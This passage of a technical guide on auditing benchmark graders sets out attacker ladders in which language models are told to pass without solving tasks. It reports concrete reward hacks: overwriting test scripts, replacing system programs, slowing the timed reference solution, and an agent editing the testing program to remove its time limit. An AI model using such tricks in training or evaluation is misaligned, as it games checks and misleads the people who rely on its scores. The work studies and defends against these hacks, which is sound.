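The jump to 112 came after Hill wrote 75 tests, each designed to fail when a particular refusal disappears, so the score was almost certain to rise. The fixes involved only four new tampered packages, so the numbers don't show that one method is better for the same effort. Writing the tests did show that nearly every refusal could fire, because Hill had to construct an input that triggered it. Two of the last seven survivors were unreachable, and Hill deleted one and excluded the other. The later version excludes three of its 146 refusals, all of which could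 fire only if a file became unreadable moments after VAC had read it.

The score also needs regular checking. It once fell from 100% to 97.2% because the tests covered only eight of the 12 refusals Hill had added. The project now repeats the measurement automatically and requires a score of at least 99%. A full run of 143 deletions took less than six minutes on one computer.

All these results come from one grader, and Hill wrote the grader, the tests and the program that made the deletions. The only outside evidence is D'Erme's audit. We therefore can't infer much from the 33% about how other graders would score, though anyone with access to a grader's code can repeat the procedure.

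### Checks that nobody wrote

After VAC reached 100%, D'Erme found another vacuous pass. Replacing a file in the package with a link to an identical file elsewhere on the computer leaves its fingerprint unchanged, so VAC accepts the package and reports that it is complete. VAC had no check for such links, so the deletion test had nothing to delete. One of Hill's own four forgeries also resulted from a missing rule. VAC did not require every data file to be read by at least one check, and the deletion test could not have revealed that omission.

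*Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) gives a smaller example. Two programs were supposed to confirm that tool calls and results in an agent's records matched one to one. Both checked that every call had a result, but not that every result had a call. Both accepted the real records.

To find a missing check, a tester has to start from the task's requirements rather than the grader's code and, for each requirement, write an answer that violates it. This also finds checks that exist but don't work. *Text2NGAC* (2026), which uses language models to turn written access rules into a formal policy, planted eight kinds of error, each aimed at a particular part of its grader. One check in the released version caught none of the errors it was meant to catch, but caught all of them after a repair.

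Deleting a check shows whether the candidates' results depend on it, but not whether it covers every way of getting the answer wrong. A check that can fire may therefore still be easy to avoid. For example, a package with a wrong stamp would reveal that VAC's stamp check had been deleted, so the check would count as tested. But before Hill's fix, a package with no stamp would have passed even with the check in place.

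Similarly, graders that reject every known wrong answer may still accept new ones. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their graders, the graders rejected all 209 damaged answers in the collection that had guided the repairs. When the researchers damaged the answers in new ways without changing the graders further, the graders accepted 23.3%.

### When the measurement is empty

The tools that test a grader can have the same fault as the grader. Hill counted seven times when a tool reported success while measuring nothing, and four of them involved tools built to detect this fault. The first run after the four fixes scored 119 out of 119. Two tests were already failing before Hill deleted anything, so the test suite failed every time and every deletion seemed to be detected. On two other occasions, VAC never started, and a script counted the error as a refusal of all 16 tampered packages.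 Another time, a wrong folder path made an automatic run skip six tests with no sign in its output.

Bhardwaj and colleagues had similar trouble with their measuring program, which at first covered only 34 tasks because it could run just one type of grader and silently skipped tasks that used other types. After they extended it to 57 tasks, 84 of 233 altered answers received no verdict. The program left these out of the error rate, which made the graders look better than they were.

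A few precautions catch most of these failures. Before each run, the unchanged grader must accept an honest answer and pass all its existing tests. The tester should also set the expected number of checks in advance. Hill showed that moving four refusals into one shared function would reduce the count from 146 to 143, and detecting one deletion would then count as checking all four.

The tester also has to record why the grader refused an answer. On Windows, the default settings for downloading VAC's files changed their line endings and therefore their fingerprints. VAC still refused all 20 of the tampered packages it had by then, so a script that checked only whether those packages were refused would have reported no problem. But VAC refused 14 of them for a different reason from the one they were meant to test, and it refused the honest package too.

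## Running a ladder of attackers

Testers have models look for ways to pass a grader without doing the task. These attacks can expose missing checks, which deleting existing checks one at a time can't reveal, as well as mistakes and tricks that testers didn't think to include in their prepared wrong answers. How often an attack works depends on what information the attacker has and how long it keeps trying, so it makes sense to use a series of attackers, called an attacker ladder, and note where the grader starts to fail.

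The field has no agreed standard ladder. The one below orders conditions that researchers have used in separate studies.

| Attacker | What it knows | Main cost | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty or constant answer | Nothing about the task | One run of the grader | Even a broken solver can earn credit |
| Fixed near-misses and templates | Common mistakes and tricks, collected in advance | One run of the grader per answer | A check is missing or too loose |
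| Blind attacker | The task and its working environment | A few model runs per task | A solver can cheat with what it normally sees |
| Hinted attacker | The same, plus exploits already known for this kind of grader | The same, plus collecting the exploits | Known tricks still work |
| Grader-reading attacker | The task and the grader's code, which it cannot change | A few model runs with longer prompts | The weakness exists, though a solver without the code may not find it |
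| Adaptive attacker | The results of its earlier attempts | Many model runs per task | Persistence is enough |
| Solver trained against the grader | Its rewards over a whole training run | A training run | The grader can teach a solver to cheat |

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) directly compares blind, hinted and grader-reading attackers, which it calls unhinted, hinted and verifier-aware. The grader-reading attacker gets the grader's code but not the hints, so a higher rung doesn't include everything below it.

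Attacks by a prompted model are cheap. Rajan paid $1.43 for Claude Sonnet 4 to propose 127 wrong fixes for 50 tasks. Zeng and colleagues allowed up to 45 attacks on each of 105 Terminal-Bench tasks, followed by one repair per task. They spent about $25 in total on GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models they used. These figures exclude the cost of the computers that run the tasks and of some model calls that judge the results.

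### Constant answers and prepared mistakes

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested a model grader by replacing students' answers with constant strings. Some had no content, such as "I don't know", some asked the grader to mark the answer correct, and some imitated its scoring format. The grader rejected over 90% in every group. The paper describes this as a strong defence, but a solver that learned to always submit one of these strings might still earn credit on up to a tenth of the questions.

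Prepared mistakes can expose faults that much more capable attackers miss. Without using a language model, Rajan made 780 wrong versions of the reference outputs for 40 TB-Science tasks by scaling the numbers, adding noise, shuffling rows, cutting the output short or filling in constants. Five of the 40 graders accepted an output that was clearly wrong. One of them checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it gave full marks even when every location of the optimum was "not a number".

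Rajan also attacked these tasks with Claude Sonnet 5.5, both blind and with the grader's code, and none of the attacks succeeded on the five faulty graders. In a longer search, an agent had an hour per task to guess how the grader worked without reading the tests, build an imitation of it and try at least three kinds of attack. It scored zero on all 61 tasks it finished, including four of the five with faulty graders. Rajan's explanation is that attackers look for shortcuts, whereas altering the outputs finds loose tolerances and fields that the grader never reads. A grader that withstands a strong attacker can therefore still fail on a lower rung of the ladder.

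### The blind audit of terminal tasks

A blind attacker gets the same information as an ordinary solver, plus an instruction to pass without solving the task. Zeng and colleagues present the work to the model as an authorised security test and tell it to stop and report if it finds no way to cheat, instead of completing the task normally.

The largest blind audit covers five collections of terminal tasks. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) ran over 40,000 attempts with several models and used a model judge to sort the results. It then ran more thorough attacks on the 395 tasks that had shown at least one hack, using Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and confirmed 331 of those tasks as hackable. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, and Zeng and colleagues later reported the same audit with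 different totals. The three teams share some members.

| Paper | Tasks audited | Hackable tasks | Hackable in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues, April | 1,860 | 331 | 14 of 89 | 3,632 |
| Zhong and colleagues, June | 1,968 | 323 | 13 of 89 | 3,632 |
| Zeng and colleagues, October | 1,860 | 409 | 47 of 89 | 3,632 |

The difference in the number of tasks audited is easy to explain. Some of the collections overlap, and 1,968 counts 108 tasks twice.

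The papers do not explain why the number of hackable tasks rose from 323 to 409. All 86 additional tasks come from the Terminal-Bench family, where the count rose from 85 to 171. The count for SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks, stayed at 238. The number of successful attacks also stayed the same, at 3,632. The same attacks cannot cover both 323 and 409 tasks, so at least one of the counts must rest on other evidence. Even counting every candidate from the first stage would give only 395. Until someone explains the difference, the safer figure is 323, or about 17% of the 1,860 distinct tasks. For Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, the hackable share could be 15% or 53%.

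Most of the successful attacks were simple. Bercovich and colleagues found that 2,243 of the 3,632 passed the tests with a program that did no meaningful work, and 428 replaced or altered system programs (an attack can belong to several categories). In one case, an agent had to write a script that monitors disk health. The script ignored the diagnostic data and classified each disk by its name, which contained words like "healthy" or "failing".

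Agents could hack many tasks in more than one way. In one SETA task, the agent must set up a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. Some agents installed empty packages with the right names, others started a dummy process that looked like the display, and others replaced the program that reports the resolutions. A tester who stops at the first success would miss the other two weaknesses.

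The audited version of Terminal-Bench is now out of date. In version 2.1, released in May, Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks. Most of the agents it compared scored higher afterwards, which suggests that many of the faults had blocked honest work rather than let cheats through. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench fixed another 19 tasks and removed eight.

Rajan attacked several current benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 5.5, usually making one blind attempt per task and one after the model had read the grader. It hacked only 2 of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1, both after reading the grader. The same procedure succeeded on 9 of 112 DeepSWE tasks and on 23 of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, whose makers had already spent 404 hours repairing it. The improvement in Terminal-Bench may be smaller than it looks, because the earlier audit averaged over 20 attempts per task.

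### Hints and the grader's code

Zeng and colleagues ran all three kinds of attacker against the original graders of three benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks consist of terminal tasks. In the third, KernelBench, the task is to write programs that run faster on a graphics processor. Each model had three attempts per task, and an attempt counted if it reached the target score and a model judge confirmed that it was a hack.

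| Benchmark | Attacker | Blind | Hinted | Grader-reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, 102 tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 23.2% | 83.3% |
| SETA, 155 tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 90.1% | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.0% | 93.1% | 80.6% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.2% | 37.8% | 92.9% |
| KernelBench, 53 tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% | 67.9% | 98.1% |
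| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5% | 88.7% | 95.6% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.9% | 27.7% | 64.2% |

*Share of attempts that succeeded, before any repair.*

These percentages are useful for comparing attackers, but they don't show how common weak graders are. Zeng and colleagues chose Terminal-Bench tasks that a weaker model could both solve and hack, and took their SETA tasks from those that Bercovich and colleagues had already found hackable.

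Reading the grader's code raised the success rate in all nine rows. But hints raised it in only five, made no difference in one and lowered it in three. GPT-5.6 Sol did better with hints than with the code on both collections of terminal tasks.

The content of the hints partly explains this. For Terminal-Bench and SETA, the attacker received eight known tricks, all of which interfere with the programs that run the tests. One is the fake download tool described earlier, and another replaces the command shell. These tricks suit a grader that runs in the environment where the agent worked. An attacker that can't get them to work loses time it could have spent looking for a weakness in the task itself. After Zeng and colleagues moved the graders to separate containers, all three models did worse on Terminal-Bench with hints than without them.

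Zhong and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same eight tricks one at a time on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks. The success rate ranged from 17% for replacing the Python interpreter to 87% for leaving a background process that waits for the test script and overwrites it. On average, half of the hinted attacks passed, compared with 39% of the blind ones. In the later study, the same model got all eight hints at once and did no better per attempt than without them. The two studies used different tasks, and Zhong and colleagues counted every pass as a success, although a model judge classified about 10% of the passing attacks as legitimate solutions. Even so, a hinted success rate means little unless you know which hints the attacker received and whether it got them one at a time or all at once.

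Hints also lowered the success rate in their KernelBench tests. When they told the attacker to carry out one of 15 published exploits, 62% of attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded, compared with 76% when it could choose its own approach. For Claude Opus 4.7, the rates were 44% and 61%. Some of the published exploits probably didn't work well on this grader, and an attacker told to use one of them couldn't switch to another approach.

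Reading the grader's code helps most in finding weaknesses that a blind attacker would be unlikely to think of. KernelBench calculates a program's speedup by dividing the reference solution's running time by the submitted program's, so an attacker can cheat by making the submission seem faster or by making the reference slower. On a task that involves averaging blocks of numbers, grader-reading attackers twice slowed the reference down while the grader was timing it. The reported speedup was 93,862-fold. Zhong and colleagues then checked 49 blind attempts at the same task, and none had used this approach.

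A blind attacker could in principle have guessed the formula, so the 49 misses do not show that such an attacker can't find the weakness. An attacker with a 1% chance of trying the trick on each attempt would miss it 49 times in a row 61% of the time. A solver may make thousands of attempts during training, and at that rate it would almost certainly find the trick.

Zhong and colleagues consider the blind attacker the realistic threat, because solvers don't normally see the grader's code during evaluation or training. They use attackers that can read the grader to anticipate what stronger blind attackers might find. But many benchmarks publish their graders, so a solver that can search the web or was trained on the code may not be blind.

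### Stronger attackers on the same rung

A better model can find many more weaknesses with the same information. Rajan gave an attacker 49 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked it for patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug. The attacker saw the bug report, the tests a fix had to pass and the first 30 lines of the reference solution. Rajan counted a task as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the reference solution.

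| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference excerpt | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The newer model found over twice as many hackable tasks by either measure. (An earlier version of the study gave 28.6% for Sonnet 4, before Rajan excluded three tasks where the only passing patches were correct.)

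The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs. With the excerpt, the runs found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks, but not all the same ones, for a total of 35 different tasks. A single run can therefore give a good estimate of the success rate per run and still miss a fifth of the tasks that repeated runs would find.

The information given to the attacker mattered almost as much as the choice of model. When Rajan withheld the reference excerpt, Sonnet 5.5's success rate fell by nearly 26 points, partly because the model often submitted the correct fix by accident without the excerpt to show which answer to avoid.

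In the Terminal-Bench results, access to the grader's code made up for a large difference between models. Claude Opus 5 succeeded three times as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro when neither could see the code, but Gemini with the code succeeded on 83.3% of attempts, more than Opus without it. A tester who can't afford, or doesn't yet have, the strongest solver the grader will face therefore has a practical reason to let a cheaper model read the grader's code.

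A low success rate can also mean that the attacker was reluctant to cheat. In the second stage of the terminal audit, Bercovich and colleagues instructed models to cheat and counted how often each one solved the task honestly instead. Claude Opus 4.6 hacked the grader in 45% of its runs, solved the task honestly in 42%, and failed to pass in 13%. Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked the grader in 69%, solved the task honestly in 2%, and failed to pass in 29%. Opus's lower hacking rate therefore doesn't show that it was worse at finding exploits, and testers should report honest solutions separately from failed attacks.

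### Attackers that learn from their attempts

An adaptive attacker uses the results of earlier attempts to choose the next one. Zhong and colleagues allow up to three attempts per round, and after each failure the attacker gets a summary of what it tried and the grader's output. Ray's search over answer templates, described earlier, was even simpler and used only the scores, but it usually found a false acceptance within two queries.

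An attacker can try to change a model judge's verdict by searching for odd strings of tokens or by trying different wordings in ordinary language. *GradingAttack* (2026) compared both approaches against models that grade students' work. Both worked, but ordinary language worked better than the more complicated token search, probably because language models are good at understanding instructions.

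A solver trained against the grader adapts the most of any attacker, because successful tricks change the solver itself. The clearest example here is the Gaia2 agent described earlier, which learned to fill its final message with text that looked like program code. Froger and colleagues' grader compares rigid details such as email identifiers exactly and uses a language model only for free text. On search tasks, only the final message counts, so the language model alone determined the verdict.

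In one published example, the user asked which contact appeared in the most calendar events. The agent said it had found the answer, but filled the message with template code where the name should have been. Froger and colleagues added a general check of the message's style, which stopped this exploit in later experiments.

Training doesn't reliably expose weaknesses, though. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of deliberately faulty grader. Some faults are trivial to exploit, such as accepting any program that contains a particular comment, while others are hard for open models to find. EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters against these graders, using many variations of the training. The models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the faulty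 grader's rewards and those of a secure grader grew five times more slowly than the reward itself. Much of that gap came from honest mistakes that the weak tests missed.

These graders were faulty by design, so the slow learning reflects the solvers' limits. A tester who had trained only one of these models and seen little hacking would have thought the graders much safer than they were.

EleutherAI then tried fine-tuning models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit, which is a cheaper way to train an attacker. When asked to look for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B found about 35% of the exploits in a test set of 13 other kinds. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about a quarter of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more consistent at exploits they could already find when asked. All of these models are small and old by current standards,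 so a stronger attacker would probably find more.

### What to decide before the first attack

Testers can change an attack success rate considerably without changing the grader, so they should decide in advance on the model, its exact instructions, the number of attempts, the budget, the tools, the target score and how they will count successes.

The budget includes time as well as money, because an attacker that runs out of time makes the grader look stronger than it is. Zhong and colleagues gave their attackers twice the task's usual time limit. Some tasks, such as the virtual display, have several weaknesses, so it also helps to decide whether to stop searching a task after the first successful attack.

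The attacker should have at least the tools that solvers will have. NIST notes that being able to run code opens up many unintended ways to solve a task, and in the Dreadnode experiments described earlier, web search let agents look up published solutions. An attacker without these tools could miss the easiest way to cheat. Testers should also decide whether the attacker sees the grader's verdict between attempts. If it doesn't, testers can generate its submissions once and rerun them on every later version of the grader, as Zhong and colleagues did for KernelBench.

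An attacker should be able to find a weakness known to exist, and Efroni's benchmark with planted hacks, described earlier, could test this. It adds two common kinds of weakness, a hidden solution and tests that the agent can read, to the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. If an attacker told to cheat can't find these, its failure against another grader is little evidence that the grader is sound. Finding them is only weak evidence of skill, since both are fairly obvious.

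The target score is simple when a grader only passes or fails an answer, but KernelBench rewards speed, so testers have to decide how large a speedup is suspicious. Zhong and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it reached a 12-fold speedup, rather than the 10-fold threshold used in their hardening runs, because a few submissions between the two were arguably legitimate. That reason is sensible, but choosing a threshold after seeing the submissions also lets testers lower the attack success rate.

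Testers can count successes per attempt or per task. Zeng and colleagues count a task as hacked if at least one of three attempts succeeds. If every attempt had the same independent chance a of success, then k attempts would give

share of tasks hacked = 1 − (1 − a)^k

For the blind Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench, the per-attempt success rate a is 0.699. If attempts succeeded independently at that rate on every task, three attempts would hack 97.3% of the tasks. The actual share was 87.3%, because successes cluster on the tasks whose graders are much easier to fool. The per-task rate therefore can't be calculated from the per-attempt rate alone.

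The two measures can also lead to different conclusions. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 23.2% of attempts both with and without hints, but it hacked 46.1% of the tasks with hints and 37.3% without them, so the hints spread the same number of successes over more tasks. The per-task rate is more useful for deciding which graders to repair, and the per-attempt rate is better for estimating how often a solver that tries to cheat would be rewarded. The per-task rate can only rise as the attacker makes more attempts, so it should be reported with the number of attempts.

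## Telling a forged pass from a genuine solution

A model told to cheat may still solve the task, so passing a grader does not necessarily reveal a weakness in it. Rajan measured how often this happened when Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked the 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. When the prompt omitted the reference fix, 28 of the model's 91 passing patches (31%) were that same fix. This fell to 6 of 141 (4%) when the prompt included the first 30 lines of the fix and an instruction to avoid them.

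The attacker sometimes described its patch as a genuine solution, calling one a "minimal true fix". A small bug may have only one short fix, and the attacker may have memorized some fixes from its training data. Either way, a correct patch is not evidence that the tests are weak. If Rajan had counted every task that the attacker passed without seeing the fix, 49% of the tasks would have looked hackable instead of 32%.

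A tester must check whether the answer is correct and, on some tasks, how the solver got it. For most coding tasks, checking correctness is enough, because a wrong answer that passes is a false acceptance whatever the solver intended. But in the security puzzles described earlier, a copied flag is identical to one an agent found by solving the puzzle, so the tester also needs a record of the run.

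| Method | What it is good for | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the text with the reference solution | Recognising copies of the reference at almost no cost | Cannot recognise a correct answer written differently |
| Run both on the same inputs | Finding differences in behaviour | Misses differences on untried inputs, and some differences are harmless |
| Hidden tests | Catching memorised results | Miss shortcuts that fit the hidden tests too, and fail honest mistakes |
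| Model judge reading the transcript | Spotting forbidden ways of getting an answer | Misses unfamiliar tricks and events outside the transcript |
| Human review | Settling disputes and unclear tasks | Too slow for thousands of runs |

### Comparing a patch with the reference fix

Rajan's check has two stages. The first compares each patch's changed lines with the reference fix's, ignoring spaces. It then compares them again without comments, treating two equivalent ways of returning nothing as the same. If the lines match, the attacker has written the reference fix.

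The second stage runs the patches that are left:

1. Claude Opus 5.5 reads the bug report, the reference fix and the patches, and writes a program that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. It marks each input as one that the bug report mentions or one that it leaves open.
2. The program runs twice with the reference fix. Rajan drops any input that gives two different results, since a patch could differ there by chance.
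3. The program runs once with each patch. If any remaining result differs from the reference result, the patch counts as different.
4. A task counts as hackable if at least one passing patch is different.

One task was to fix how Django, a web framework, handled a type of object that holds raw bytes. Three of the attacker's patches passed. One returned the word "memoryview", the name of the object's type, instead of the bytes. Another converted the bytes to text and back, which crashes if they aren't valid text. The third used a different command from the reference fix but always returned the same bytes. Comparing the text of the patches with the reference fix would have made all three look suspect, but running them showed that the third was correct.

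The check lowered the rate in Rajan's original audit, which used the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker. The tests accepted 25 patches on 14 of the 49 tasks, an unchecked rate of 28.6%. The first stage removed five patches, which left three tasks with no passing patch and lowered the rate to 11/49, or 22.4%. The second stage cleared two more patches, but the rate stayed the same because both tasks had another passing patch that behaved differently.

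This check needs complete submissions. In a smaller audit of R2E-Gym, Rajan had saved only excerpts, so could conclude only that between two and four of the 16 tasks were hackable.

### Different behaviour that isn't wrong

A patch can behave differently from the reference fix and still be correct, because the task may not specify every behaviour. In another Django task, the bug report is about a function that mishandles an empty list. One of the attacker's patches fixes this for empty lists only, while the reference fix also covers other empty collections. Those aren't in the report, so the patch arguably fixes the reported bug.

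A stricter rule counts only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions, but it can miss real hacks. One patch worked only for a property named "bar", the name used in the test, yet the program found a difference only on inputs that the report doesn't cover. The labels are also debatable. The patch that converts bytes to text wasn't labeled as failing on an input the report mentions, although Rajan considers such bytes to be exactly the case the report describes.

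Before running the 20 patches that remained after the first stage, Rajan also read them and judged which were hacks. The same 25 passing patches therefore give four different rates.

| What counts | Patches | Tasks | Share of the 49 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pass | 25 | 14 | 28.6% |
| Different behaviour on any input | 18 | 11 | 22.4% |
| A hack, in Rajan's reading | 11 | 8 | 16.3% |
| Different behaviour on an input in the bug report | 5 | 4 | 8.2% |

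On larger projects, even a difference from the reference solution on a stated requirement is usually weak evidence of a mistake. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from the DeepSWE leaderboard, and 542 of them (40%) gave a different result from the reference on something the instructions mention. Two model reviewers agreed that 47 of those were wrong. A stricter model review confirmed 12 of the 47, judged 20 harmless and was unsure about 15.

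TestJack, the audit that writes new tests for each passing answer, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs, compared with Rajan's 0.9%. The two audits used different models and runs, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But 43.5% is close to the 40% Rajan had before any review, which suggests much of the gap comes from how each audit treats differences from the reference. A new test that the reference passes can still check for something the task never required. Rajan's 0.9% is probably too low, because tests written for the 12 confirmed cases also rejected 19 other patches that nobody had reviewed.

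When a patch differs from the reference solution, the reference is sometimes at fault. Rajan's model reviewer classified as harmless 91 of the SWE-smith training patches that differed from the reference on a case in the task description. Fifteen of those patches followed the description more closely than the reference did.

### What hidden tests catch

Hidden tests are useful when there is no complete reference solution to run, or when running it on new inputs would take too long. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests with model judges and human review. It gave three coding agents 154 hard contest problems and held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. The agents could read and edit the remaining tests.

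Fourteen submissions passed all the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacks, and three used a rule of thumb that worked on many inputs but didn't solve the problem. The other four were honest attempts, but three were too slow and one overlooked an unusual case. Failing a hidden test is therefore good evidence that an answer is wrong, but not that the solver cheated.

The hidden tests also missed some wrong answers. Three of Claude Code's rule-of-thumb solutions passed every test because the problem's tests weren't varied enough. Hidden tests also don't help against an attacker that has tampered with the program that runs them, unless the tester runs them in a clean environment.

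### How reliable model judges are

The judges in *EvilGenie* saw the problem and the final program. On clearly specified problems, GPT-5 as judge raised one false alarm and missed no known hack. But people reviewed mainly submissions that a judge or another automatic method had flagged, so a hack that all these methods missed would have counted as honest. There were also only 12 known hacks.

The judges did worse on nine problems whose tests were faulty or rejected valid answers. One problem asks for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but for one input the tests accept only 20250126 and 1. On these nine problems, GPT-5 raised two false alarms and missed two hacks. The judges couldn't see the tests, so code written to match a faulty test looked like an honest mistake. People may disagree about these cases too, since matching a faulty test could be the only way to pass.

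Larger audits also depend on judges. In the June 2026 audit of terminal tasks, attackers passed 4,848 times, and a model judge classified 75% of the passes as hacks. Zhong and colleagues manually checked the first 49 tasks on which the judge had found a hack, and all 49 were hackable. If those tasks are typical, the share of wrongly flagged tasks is probably below about 6%. But the check could not reveal hacks among the roughly 1,200 passes that the judge had classified as genuine solutions.

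To measure how many hacks go undetected, a tester needs reliably labeled transcripts of both honest and dishonest runs. METR (2025) published such a collection, MALT, which includes 103 cases of agents bypassing or ignoring a task's constraints without being prompted to. METR's best model judges caught 80% to 90% of misbehaving runs while flagging 5% of honest ones.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test with some newer models. At the same false-alarm rate, the best judges caught nearly all the reward hacking. According to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, GPT-5 caught 98% of it, and the study found three false alarms for every two real catches. Hall and Thompson conclude that judges are useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet practical where missing a single case would be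 serious.

False alarms are a bigger problem when hacking is rare in the runs under review. Suppose a judge catches 98% of hacks and flags 5% of honest runs. In 100,000 ordinary runs, of which 1% are hacks, it catches 980 hacks and raises 4,950 false alarms. In 1,000 passes by an attacker, of which 75% are hacks, it catches 735 hacks and raises about 12 false alarms. The false alarms would overwhelm anyone reviewing ordinary runs, but the judge would work well for sorting an attacker's passes. However, its error rates may be different on an attacker's passes. An attacker that solves the task may have spent most of the run looking for ways to cheat, so its transcript can look more suspicious than an ordinary honest one.

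A judge's accuracy also depends on the kind of transcript. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 5,021 examples from six datasets. The best were right over 93% of the time, but the four strongest models that completed every dataset were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on long transcripts of agents using tools, the kind that attacks on agent benchmarks produce. False-alarm rates ranged from 2.2% to 35.3%, so you can infer little about one judge from another's results.

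### Honest failures and unfamiliar tricks

Honest mistakes can raise a score just as cheating can. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task in which an agent matches orders with delivery records. The agent's score is the share of orders on its list that it marks complete. One agent matches half the orders correctly and removes the rest from its list. Another works through every order, gets half of them wrong and marks them all complete. Both score 100% with only half the orders matched correctly.

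To tell them apart, Kezendirane undoes the suspected trick and recalculates the score. With the missing orders back on the list, the first agent's score drops to 50%, while the second agent's stays at 100%. This shows whether the trick raised the score, but not whether the agent meant to cheat or was confused.

Kezendirane then had judges review 14 runs with attempted exploits and 35 honest failures.

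| Judge | Exploit attempts caught | Honest failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt listing two forbidden actions | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt defining manipulation by its effect | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, prompt defining manipulation by its effect | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Program with two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

Changing the prompt mostly exchanged one of the small model's errors for the other. The fixed rules did best because Kezendirane wrote them for these two tricks, so they can't catch anything else. A third trick raises the share of completed orders by adding unrequired ones to the list and completing them. Gemini usually described this trick accurately but flagged none of the 30 runs, even with the prompt that defined manipulation by its effect on the score. When given the full transcript, the small model flagged all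 25 runs in the second round of this test, but its explanations described actions that never happened.

A reviewer should therefore check the judge's account of what happened as well as its verdict. This is easier when the judge has to cite specific evidence. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), every command in the transcript is numbered, and the judge must list the ones that carried out the hack, so a reviewer can read a few commands instead of the whole run.

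A transcript may still lack the decisive evidence. *BenchShield* (2026) has the benchmark's infrastructure record what affects the score, such as changes to files that the grader trusts. Its system used these records to judge whether an agent had exploited a weakness. It left 18 of 144 runs undecided and was right on 96% of the rest. A model that was given only the task, the transcript and the outcome was right 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The tasks were selected so that a verdict requires evidence from the run itself, so this result doesn't contradict the much better scores in *RH-Detect*.

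The records also help when an agent tries a trick that has no effect. In *EvilGenie*, Google's Gemini CLI edited the testing program to remove its time limit, but its solution was correct and also passed the original tests. Gabor and colleagues count this as reward hacking, which is reasonable in a study of how agents behave. In a test of the grader, though, it shouldn't count as a false acceptance, because the solution was correct.

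### Why a leaderboard can't validate an audit

Checking every pass takes work, so it is tempting to validate an audit with existing results instead. If the flagged tasks really have weak tests, solvers should pass them more often than other tasks. The 134 public submissions described earlier seem to confirm this, with a gap of 28.6 percentage points for the 28 tasks that Claude Sonnet 5.5 had hacked. (The match with the 28.6% above is a coincidence.)

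But most of that gap arose because the attacker could flag only tasks it could pass. For example, suppose solvers pass 70% of the time on 30 tasks within their reach and 5% of the time on 20 others, and an attacker flags 15 of the 30 at random. Solvers then pass the flagged tasks 70% of the time and the remaining 35 tasks only 33% of the time. The gap is 37 points, even though weak tests contributed nothing to it.

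Rajan's attacker passed 32 tasks, including the 28 it hacked, and flagging all 32 gives a gap of 27.1 points. Rajan also compared the real flags with 2,000 random sets. Random flags on tasks of similar difficulty almost never produced a gap as large as the real one. When the random sets also matched the real flags in the number of tasks the attacker could pass, they produced a gap that large 9% of the time. The modest difference mentioned earlier appeared only after Rajan pooled three attacker runs.

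The original audit shows that this test can mislead, because its list with three mistakes would have looked better than the corrected one if judged by the leaderboard alone. Its 14 unchecked flags gave a gap of 14.1 points, and 123 of the 134 submissions did better on the flagged tasks. This agreement is weak evidence because all the submissions attempted the same 49 tasks, so a few easy tasks among the flags would help nearly all of them. Random flags produced a gap that large 8% of the time. When Rajan removed the three tasks that the attacker had solved rather than forged, the gap fell to 7.6 points, which random flags matched 25% of the time.

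## Repairing a grader without refusing correct answers

Once a tester has confirmed a forgery, someone has to change the grader so that the forgery fails and correct answers still pass. A stricter test is no help if the agent can replace the program that runs it, so it makes sense to work in this order:

1. Separate grading from the solver's workspace.
2. Let in only the outputs that the grader needs.
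3. Recompute results instead of trusting the solver's report of them.
4. Tighten the checks.

### From separation to stricter checks

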